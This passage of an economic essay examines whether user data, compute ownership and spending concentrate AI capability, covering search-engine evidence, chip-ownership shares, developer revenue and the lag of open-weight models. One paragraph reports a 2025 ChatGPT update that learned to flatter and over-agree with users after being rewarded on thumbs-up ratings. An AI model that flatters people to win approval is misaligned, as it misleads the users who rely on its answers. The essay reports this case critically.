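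Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it depends on strong assumptions. One is that extra search data affects clicks only by changing which results Bing shows and in what order. But the effect of sharing data stays small even with the strongest response to quality that their data allow. Their estimates also fit older evidence fairly well. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) studied new queries on two large search engines and found a gain of about 2 points when a query went from 300 to 1,900 searches. Allcott's team predicts 1.5 points for the same change.

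These results seem to conflict with the Cliqz experiment, but they are about companies of very different sizes. Cliqz had so little data on most queries that any more would have helped. Bing already has a great deal, and adding Google's data would multiply it only by about nine, or a little over three doublings. He and colleagues had warned that scale might matter only in a range that any viable entrant could easily reach. The Cliqz experiment suggests that this range is not so easy to reach. So a shortage of data can keep a newcomer out of the market, but it explains little of the gap between the two largest companies.

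The shape of Bing's learning curve also affects whether a lead grows. If quality rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of data, a company with nine times as much data as its rival keeps the same quality advantage when both double their data, and the advantage shrinks if the rival's data grows faster. The loop would widen the lead only if the quality gap drew enough users to the leader to raise the ratio of the two companies' data, and in search the gap hardly affects that ratio.

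### What developers of language models get from their users

Developers of language models collect data from use, but they can't train on all of it. OpenAI's policies in 2025 allowed it to train on chats from consumer versions of ChatGPT unless the user opted out, but it did not train on business customers' data by default. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, and it also excluded business customers. Its training data for Claude Opus 5 included such chats and sessions.

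These policies weaken the link between revenue and data. A bank that pays millions of dollars for a model adds a lot to demand for chips but usually nothing to the next model's training set. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, similarly says that a business's customised version of a generative AI model can improve as the business uses it, but the data doesn't reach the general model. That is closer to learning within one user, which helps the provider keep that customer but not win others.

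Users' messages would add fairly little as plain text. Suppose that 100 million people each write 150 words a day and let the developer train on them. They would produce about 7 trillion tokens a year, enough to enlarge a dataset of 36 trillion tokens by a fifth. By the rough fourth-root rule from the Chinchilla law, a developer short of data would then want only about 5% more compute. Much of the text would also be repetitive or too private to use.

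The messages may be more useful as practice problems, because they show what people want a model to do. If a model attempts a 200-token request 16 times, writes 5,000 tokens each time and trains on every attempt, generation and training together take about 500 times as much compute as training once on the request itself. This is probably the most plausible way for user data to raise demand for chips and complete the feedback loop between product use and improvement. But it works only if the developer can score the attempts, and a request alone doesn't show what a good answer is.

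Developers can get that judgement without relying on users, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT in 2022. Most of the prompts came from customers, but about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then trained the first to write answers that the second would score highly. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The rankings covered only about 33,000 prompts.

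This very large gain from a very small dataset suggests a learning curve that is steep at the start. In Hagiu and Wright's terms, that helps entrants, because a new company could write or buy 33,000 prompts and hire 40 people. A lasting advantage would depend on how much a developer gains from having a billion chats instead of a million, which the experiment doesn't show.

Coding tools are a better source of feedback, since programmers accept or reject each suggestion as they work. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported on a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company rewarded the model for suggestions that people accepted and penalised it for those they rejected. It released each new version, collected responses within about two hours, and trained again. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the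 previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

This is one of the few published gains from user feedback in a working product, but it is smaller than it sounds. The model made 0.79 times as many suggestions, and programmers accepted them at 1.28 times the previous rate. Multiplying the two gives 1.01, so for the same number of requests, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. The model had mainly learned to withhold suggestions that programmers would reject. That makes it less distracting, but isn't evidence that it got better at programming. Cursor also didn't report results with less data, such as a tenth as much, so we can't tell how the gain depends on the amount of data.

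User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after a few days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too much. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. People often approve of an answer because they like it rather than because it is right, so more feedback of this kind would teach the model more precisely what people like without solving the problem.

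### Whether the results from search carry over

Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether generative AI has the same feedback loop as earlier digital products. *Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) uses the Google search case to argue that companies gain market power by controlling where future data comes from and who can use it, more than by accumulating datasets. *Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets* (Ribera Martínez, 2026) argues that regulators are wrong to apply rules made for older platforms, because learning across users and learning from a single user work differently in markets for language models. Both papers make legal and conceptual arguments, and neither measures how much a model improves with use.

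User data probably matters less for language models than for search engines. A search engine needs clicks on the same or similar queries to learn which results people prefer. A language model has learned from trillions of tokens of text before its first user arrives, and it can often answer a question nobody has asked before. An entrant's model therefore doesn't start with the weakness on rare requests that Cliqz had. Hagiu and Wright describe a similar change in speech recognition. Older programs improved as they adapted to one person's voice, which made customers reluctant to leave. Later programs trained on existing collections of recordings and worked for almost anyone from the start, so many companies could offer them.

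Agents may be an exception. There is plenty of public text about how to do office work, but there are few public records of an AI system doing it, including its mistakes and corrections. Hagiu and Wright quote the founder of x.ai, a start-up that made an AI assistant for scheduling meetings (unrelated to Elon Musk's xAI), on whether Google's huge store of emails and calendars was a threat. He replied that Google had no relevant data, because its records contained no negotiations between an AI agent and a person. The only way to get such data was to put an agent to work and see how people responded. If this is true of agents in general, companies with many customers will have records that others can't copy from the web, and the records of rare failures will be the most valuable. But developers can also pay experts to set tasks or build simulated workplaces, and nobody has published a comparison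 of how well these replace real use.

Quality may also attract users to AI products more strongly than it does to search engines. Most people never compare search engines, but a company that spends heavily on a coding model has good reason to test several, and it can often switch between them easily. That would strengthen the last step of the loop, but it would also make a leader easier to overtake, because customers who leave quickly for a better model take their future data with them.

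The history of chatbots so far doesn't suggest a very strong feedback loop between usage and model quality. ChatGPT has had far more users than Anthropic's Claude since both came out, but Anthropic's models have often matched or beaten OpenAI's at programming. This should not have happened if the number of users decided which model was best. The evidence is weak, though, because the two companies also differ in staff, methods and compute, and Anthropic's customers may supply more of the data that helps with code.

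A developer could settle much of this by repeating the Cliqz experiment with a language model. It would train the same model on a tenth, a half and all of its user feedback, keep the compute the same, and test each version on common and rare tasks. Training another version on data from paid experts would show how easily a rival could replace the feedback. The leading developers have the data for this, but none is known to have published such a test. Until one does, a reasonable guess is that user data gives a moderate advantage in coding tools and agents. For general chatbots, there is little sign of an advantage large enough to decide who leads.

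## How compute becomes concentrated

The fourth link of the argument is that growing demand for hardware concentrates compute in a few companies, because few can pay for it. The degree of concentration depends on whether one counts the companies that make AI chips, those that own them, those that rent and use them, or the countries where data centres stand and whose laws govern them. Concentration can be high on one of these counts and low on another.

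### Makers, owners, users and host countries

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) described chip design and manufacture as highly concentrated, with several bottlenecks in the supply chain. Google is now a serious rival to Nvidia in chip design. Its TPU chips gave it almost 4 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a fifth of the 20 million sold by then, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. More designers don't necessarily mean more chips, though, because they compete for the same scarce high-bandwidth memory.

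For ownership, the simplest measure of concentration is the combined share of the largest few. The five largest owners had 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. This measure would be the same whether the five were equal or one of them had nearly everything. Economists therefore also use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the percentage shares:

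HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Squaring each owner's share gives large owners extra weight. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal owners score 1,000. The table applies the index to Epoch AI's estimates for each company, as reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026).

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
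| Google | 5 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.3% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5% | 25 |
| All five | 14.25 million | 71.3% | 1,239 |

The remaining 29% adds almost nothing to the index if many small companies own it, and about 140 points if each of its owners holds as many chips as Oracle, so the index is between about 1,240 and 1,380. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, so the ownership of AI chips is not highly concentrated by that standard.

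The index slightly understates concentration for a developer that wants to rent chips, because it includes Meta, which has no cloud business. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, though that figure includes ordinary computing as well as AI.

The companies that use the most compute are often not the ones that own it. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321 billion that had not yet started, as Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports. OpenAI also rents nearly all its chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five American developers used at the end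 of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.6 to 0.7 million |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million chips, which is 38% of the world's running chips if new chips take three months to install and 51% if they take six. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that the five probably used under half, with OpenAI and Anthropic together using 15 to 20%. On the three-month assumption, the squares of the five percentage shares sum to about 325, so use was much less concentrated than ownership.

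Computing power is divided less evenly among countries than among companies. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled a list of about 500 large AI computer systems. In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of their total computing power and China 15%. Companies held 80% of the total, up from 40% in 2019, with governments and universities holding the rest. These figures are rough because the list covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Nobody seems to have published a more recent count by location.

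Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, compared with 15% in Pilz and colleagues' list. The two figures may be compatible, because the lower one is for ownership at the end of 2025, after China's share had fallen, and leaves out smuggled chips. Smuggling probably explains little of the gap, though. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, and even 200,000 H100s would add only one percentage point. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

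### Spreading the cost of training

Training is a one-off cost, while the cost of inference grows with use. If training costs F, inference costs c per million tokens, and the developer sells q million tokens, its average cost per million is

F/q + c

Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on training, and inference costs both of them $2 per million tokens. One sells 1,000 trillion tokens, so training adds $1 per million and the total cost is $3. The other sells 100 trillion, so training adds $10 and the total is $12. The larger developer can make a profit charging $5 per million, while its rival would lose money at that price.

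Vipra and Korinek concluded from this that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, meaning one producer can serve the market more cheaply than several. The tendency is stronger because the same model can plan holidays and check code, which spreads its cost over customers in many industries. They expected intense competition among less capable models, which cost less to train.

High training costs concentrate compute only indirectly. If one developer trained a single model for everybody, the world would need fewer chips for training. But that developer would attract the customers, so it would need most of the chips used for inference, and its revenue would pay for a larger training run next time.

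Three years later there is still no monopoly, and OpenAI, the early leader, has lost its lead in revenue. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, report that OpenAI's revenue tripled in a year to an annual rate of over $40 billion. Anthropic's reportedly rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $65 billion by the end of July 2026. If the cost advantage of scale were decisive, OpenAI's larger size should have protected its lead.

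The growth of the market helps explain why it didn't. If both developers in the example sell ten times as much, training adds 10 cents per million tokens for the larger one and $1 for the smaller one, so the difference between them falls from $9 to 90 cents. A fast-growing market therefore has room for more developers, as long as the cost of a competitive model stays the same. If both also spend ten times as much on training, the difference returns to $9. In practice, training costs have risen steeply because developers use their higher revenue to train better models. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek judged that computing costs were not yet high enough to keep newcomers out for long, but expected the real barrier to come with larger models.

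### Outbidding other buyers

When chips are scarce, the companies that earn the most from them can pay the most for them. Patel (2026) estimates in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that Anthropic earns up to $50 million on each megawatt of compute, which costs it $10 to $15 million. If the price rose to $15 million, a company that earns $12 million per megawatt would have to stop buying, while Anthropic would still have up to $35 million per megawatt left for staff, research and profit.

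Anthropic's accounts agree reasonably well with Patel's figure of $50 million in revenue per megawatt of inference. In the third quarter of 2026, the company had revenue of $17 billion and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). That is $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of compute, or $17 to $26 million per megawatt at Patel's costs. But the accounts also include compute for research and training, while Patel's figure covers only inference. If 40% of the compute served customers, as in 2025, revenue would be $43 to $65 million for each megawatt that did so.

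But a company should base its bid on what the next megawatt will earn, which can be much less than the average. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, while its spending on compute rose by about $4.3 billion, so each extra dollar spent on compute came with only about $1.25 of extra revenue. This is partly because Anthropic bought about half of its compute on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. Some of the new compute may also have gone to research that will earn money later. On these figures, Anthropic could still outbid others, but with a much thinner margin than the $50 million suggests.

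A 2026 deal between two frontier developers is an example of outbidding. xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports a price of up to $15 billion a year. If all of that were for Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, more than four times the $1.34 that Epoch AI assumes for Meta. The true price per chip is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still be paying a large premium. xAI presumably expected to earn more by renting the chips to Anthropic than by using them for its own models.

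### How quickly two companies could take most of the compute

Epoch AI uses a simple example to show what happens when the leaders grow faster than the industry. Suppose that two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their amount each year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world total triples. After t years their share is

20% × (4/3)^t

The next table sets the world's compute at the start to 1.

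| Years | World | Two companies | Everyone else | Share of the two companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 27% |
| 2 | 9 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 36% |
| 3 | 27 | 12.8 | 14.2 | 47% |
| 4 | 81 | 51.2 | 29.8 | 63% |
| 5 | 243 | 204.8 | 38.2 | 84% |

Epoch AI rounds the two companies' final share to 80%. Everyone else's compute still grows 48-fold over the five years, but its annual growth slows from 2.75-fold in the first year to 1.28-fold in the fifth. The trend cannot continue much longer, because the two companies' share would reach 100% after about five and a half years.

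Starting from the end of 2025, the two companies in this example would pass half of the world's AI compute in early 2029. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to reach that share by 2028. He says they are taking about a third of the compute coming online in 2026. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, gives more of his figures in *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, with half of new capacity going to OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2027. The newest chips would do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so recent additions would soon provide more compute than everything older.

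A company that starts with less than half of the world's AI chips and gets half of all new ones will approach half of the total but never reach it, however quickly the new chips improve. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 3.3 gigawatts at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 18 in the world if OpenAI's ratio of power to chips was typical. If they take a third of the additions in 2026 and half in 2027, they will have about 38 of 98 gigawatts. They would then need about 65% of the additions in 2028 to end that year with half of the total. Giving newer chips more weight could lower this to around 55%. So the forecast depends on the two companies continuing to outbid others even after they are getting half of all new chips.

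Patel also has a business interest in the subject, because his company, SemiAnalysis, sells research on chips and data centres, and that research is worth more if investors expect the boom to last. Pilz and colleagues point out that the company's data-centre model is not open to public analysis, so outsiders can't check the estimates behind such forecasts.

More recent figures make his date plausible. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, also estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. World capacity grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year that Epoch AI measured, somewhat more slowly than its average since 2022. If a dollar keeps buying the same amount of compute, the two companies' combined compute grows about 3.4-fold a year. If a dollar buys 30% more each year, as it has for chips in the past, their compute grows about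 4.4-fold. Their share of world capacity would then rise from 18% at the end of 2025 to between 24% and 31% at the end of 2026. If they get a third of the capacity added this year, as Patel reports, their share would be about 28%.

If those growth rates continued, the two companies would pass half between late 2027 and autumn 2029. The range is wide because nobody outside the companies knows what they pay per chip. Higher rental prices in 2026 make the slower estimate more credible. Patel's forecast is within the range, but it requires several more years of growth at a rate few companies of this size have achieved.

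### Limits on further concentration

The total supply of chips will limit the leading companies more as their share rises. A company with a tenth of the world's compute can double its share by renting chips that others would have used, but one with most of the compute can grow only about as fast as chip production does. Epoch AI expects total spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. If chips get 30% cheaper per unit of compute each year, quadrupling compute annually would require spending to roughly triple each year. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to reach over $9 trillion by 2029, which would be possible only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

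Finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, as *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) argues from Anthropic's example. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to Mowshowitz, and its suppliers are sharing the risk. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a new company that buys Broadcom's chips and leases them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults.

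These arrangements depend on Anthropic continuing to grow. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a lower total for the company's commitments than Mowshowitz's $800 billion, probably because they count different contracts. Even on the lower figure, Anthropic's cash would cover less than a quarter of its commitments, and its customers can leave at any time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that the company's margins would be under great pressure if demand slowed. In a downturn, the contracts that secured Anthropic's share of compute during the boom could therefore force it to give up some of that compute.

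Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to be the main constraint on very large sites. If past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will have 2 million chips and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial facility uses. Developers can partly avoid this limit by spreading a training run over several sites. A power shortage may help the largest companies, because they can reserve power years ahead. Some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years.

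Rival clouds and chip designers make it harder for any one supplier to decide which developers get the most compute, but they don't prevent a few developers from using most of it. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX, so it has alternatives if one raises its price. Google and Amazon can also bargain with Nvidia because they have their own chips. But Google and SpaceX compete with Anthropic in AI models, and either could keep more chips for itself when contracts end.

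### Data, revenue and capital

User data explains little of the rise in OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of compute. OpenAI serves around a billion people, far more than Anthropic, yet Anthropic has higher revenue and its spending on compute is growing faster. Many of Anthropic's customers are businesses, and by default it does not train on their data. Vipra and Korinek judged in 2023 that chats with users improve a model but give a relatively minor advantage compared with the savings from scale.

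Data could still affect the two companies' compute, but only by raising their revenue, if feedback from coding tools makes a model better and the better model earns more. If such feedback raised their revenue by 10%, and they kept spending the same fraction of it on compute, a combined 20% share of compute would rise to 22% at most.

Investors' money mattered more at the start. Patel notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly lost money until 2026 and covered the losses with venture capital. Since then, Anthropic's customers have paid for most of its compute. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it has used up about $10 billion, roughly what it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Capital is important again for chips that Anthropic has ordered but not yet received, because lenders and suppliers have to believe in revenue it hasn't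 earned yet.

Data more plausibly explains who owns the chips, but a large and profitable older business seems to have been enough to buy them, with or without an unusual amount of data about users. Google and Meta own about 36% of the world's AI compute, and they paid for much of it with profits from advertising, which depends on records of what people search for and watch. Those records helped fund the chips whether or not anyone trained a language model on them. But Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle own another 35%, and they earned their money mainly from software, cloud computing and online shopping.

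## Whether concentrated compute means concentrated capability

The last step in the argument is that the companies with the most compute also have the most capable AI. "Capability" can mean the quality of a company's best model, or how hard a problem it can solve. It can also mean the total work a company can do with AI, which depends on how many copies of the model it can run. Compute affects total work much more directly than quality. People who disagree about this step often have different meanings of "capability" in mind.

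### The same model on ten times the chips

Suppose two companies have the same model, with 100 billion active parameters. The larger company has 1 million H100-equivalents and the smaller one has 100,000. Generating a token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its peak, but it runs much slower when generating text because it spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. At 10% of the peak, a chip produces 500 tokens a second, enough for ten agents that each write 50 tokens a second. The smaller company can therefore run 1 million agents at once and the larger one 10 million, although their models would get the same score on any test.

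The larger company can serve ten times as many customers. It gains less if it puts all its agents on one project, since some steps have to wait for others. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, ten agents finish 5.3 times as fast as one, but 1,000 agents finish only 8% faster than 100.

It can also let the model think for longer about each task. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its Intelligence Index at a low effort setting and 58 at the maximum, for about ten times the cost per task. If both companies ran this model on the same number of tasks, the larger could use the maximum setting while the smaller could use only the low one. Their customers would see a 23-point difference, so extra compute can improve results even when both companies use the same model.

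### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, so a company that doesn't train a frontier model itself can still get roughly the quality of the best open-weight one. Most developers of open-weight models have far less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic. If their models are nearly as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, model quality is less concentrated than compute.

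Epoch AI compares models with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of 8 points, or four months. Epoch AI had found a three-month gap for January 2023 to October 2025.

The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. An open model counted as caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of repeated calculations with resampled scores. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the gap rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

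Raschka (2026) gives more recent figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a different index, also from Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the first public closed model that scored at least as well and counted the days since its release.

| Model | Developer | Score | Days behind when the weights came out | Days behind on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
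| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Anthropic | 368 | | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 337 | 64 | 93 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 323 | 175 | 177 |

Kimi's delay grew by 29 days because 29 days passed, so any such figure depends on the measurement date. The order of the two open models is more informative. Amazon owned about an eighth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, yet its model is about three months behind one from a Chinese start-up. Amazon rents many of its chips to customers, including Anthropic, and may not have tried to build the strongest model it could. But owning compute isn't enough to have the best model.

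The gap between open-weight models and the leader looks larger on tests that developers can't see in advance. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index so that 60% of it came from tests with private questions or answers. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one. Days earlier, Franzen (2026) had reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index. On the new version, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Kimi 46.

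One explanation, which Epoch AI considers plausible, is that developers of open models train more heavily on material that resembles the public tests. But Artificial Analysis also replaced easier tests with harder ones, which can reveal larger differences between models. Both changes happened at once, so the new scores can't separate the two effects. The results also vary by subject. Kimi scored higher than any other model on one test of work in a computer terminal, but only 34% on a test of scientific research tasks, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

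Tests of particular skills show similar delays. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for cyberattack skills in October 2026 and about seven months for understanding photos of half-built furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Overall, the evidence suggests the best open-weight models are three to seven months behind the best public closed ones.

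Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A leading developer finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then others work out how it did so. The researchers tested models from three periods and found that with each new period, open models took about half as long as in the previous one to match the period's first closed model. In the most recent period, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The trend rests on three data points, and it measures the time taken to match a model that the leaders have usually improved on by then. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the researchers' tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

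### Why a large gap in compute becomes a short delay

A tenfold lead in compute gives the leader an advantage of only a few months, because everyone's training runs grow quickly while the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of that fall, which range from a halving every eight months to a fourfold drop each year.

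Suppose that every developer's training compute grows fivefold a year and that better methods make each FLOP three times as useful. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. If the leader has R times as much compute as a follower, and nothing else differs, the follower reaches the leader's current level after

ln(R)/ln(15) years

When R is 10, that is about ten months. If the follower can also learn from the leader's model, and doing so helps as much as having d times the compute, R becomes R/d.

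| Leader's advantage in training compute | Delay without learning from the leader | Delay if learning from the leader triples effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 months | none |
| 10 times | 10 months | 5 months |
| 30 times | 15 months | 10 months |
| 100 times | 20 months | 16 months |

A developer's delay in matching the leader's model quality grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, but the number of copies it can run is proportional to its compute. By this estimate, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute is less than two years behind in quality, but can run only a hundredth as many copies of a model of the same size.

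The calculation also shows that measuring the gap in months can be misleading. If training compute grew only twofold a year, the five-month delay in the table would become eight months, even though the follower still had a tenth of the leader's compute. Delays are short today partly because the whole industry is growing so fast.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, though it labels that number speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one-eleventh as much. It scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5, a difference well within the margin of error. At a threefold gain in compute efficiency per year, better methods explain a factor of only about 1.7 over that period. The remaining factor of nearly seven could come from learning from stronger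 models, from differences in how the companies train, or from an error in the estimate for GPT-5.

### Learning from the leaders

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer with a tenth of the compute can compete at the frontier. Its main point is that a better method closes the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the larger one. If both make their training three times as efficient, the larger one still has ten times as much effective compute.

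Published research helps followers a lot. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But the leaders also read smaller developers' research, and they have more chips to apply it with. Even a follower that learned every detail of a new model on its release day would need perhaps three months for its own training run.

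Distillation favours followers more clearly, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. Distillation doesn't take much text. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The benefit depends on what the smaller model has to do. In one experiment, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97.3%, but only 33.8% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

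A leader can limit distillation by keeping its strongest model private or restricting who can use it. Distillation also can't replace all of a model's reinforcement learning, so a follower still needs practice tasks and chips to run them on.

### Who gains most from efficiency

Marty and Warin argue in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* (CIRANO, 2025) that efficiency doesn't remove the advantage of scale. They find that very few companies and countries have "model-weight-setting capacity", the ability to train a frontier model instead of adapting someone else's. A challenger that matches last year's leader must keep doubling or tripling its spending every year, or within a few years it will be spending a tenth of what it needs.

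DeepSeek is their main test case. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and its speculative guess is that o1, a similar OpenAI model, took ten times as much. When R1 came out in January 2025, Raschka's index put it only 130 days behind the best closed models. Marty and Warin accept that DeepSeek's methods narrowed the gap, but conclude that they reduce the need for compute only "at the margin". Since DeepSeek published much of its work, companies with far more chips could use it too.

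Later results support Marty and Warin's conclusion about scale better than their list of companies. In October 2026, DeepSeek's best downloadable model scored 32 on Artificial Analysis's new index, compared with 58 for the leader, so its early efficiency had not been enough to match the best models. Marty and Warin named OpenAI, Google, Meta, Baidu and Huawei as able to train frontier models, and Anthropic only as a possibility. Anthropic now leads, and the strongest Chinese open-weight models come from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. A list of who held the most data and chips in 2025 was a poor guide to who would have the best models a year later. Marty and Warin's claim about geography has held up better, since all of these companies are American or Chinese.

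The argument that efficiency spreads capability is strongest when the task stays the same. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A company that needs AI to sort invoices can soon do so cheaply, whoever leads in AI.

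When firms compete with each other, efficiency gains they all share may not change their relative positions. If two trading firms both get models three times as efficient, neither gains an advantage over the other. If some methods work better in larger training runs, as Epoch AI says the transformer does, the firm with more compute benefits more. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, expects them to take a growing share of repetitive work (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, 2026). It says elsewhere that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. If that continues, open models could handle most tasks while the leading closed-model companies earn most of the money.

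### What could widen the gap

Public scores may understate the leaders' advantage because developers use their models internally before releasing them. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release. For Anthropic's Mythos, they consider a delay of 114 days between the end of training and the release of Fable, the public model based on it. If a leader typically works with a new model for four months before selling it, a three-month lead in public scores could be a seven-month lead in practice. Open developers also hold models back, but Moonshot released Kimi's weights only 12 days after announcing the model.

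Private data could lengthen the delay. Interconnects expects closed developers to dominate in at least one technical area, potentially by training directly on users' feedback. But the advantage from user data is probably moderate at most, so other developers could still catch up.

AI-assisted research could matter more, because it would turn a lead in the total work a company's models can do into a lead in the quality of those models. A company with more chips can run more copies of its best model as researchers and give them more compute for experiments. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged the benefit noticeable at most, but expected it to grow within a few years. If it does, the quality gap could widen even while the ratio of compute between companies stays the same.

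### Why total work is more concentrated than quality

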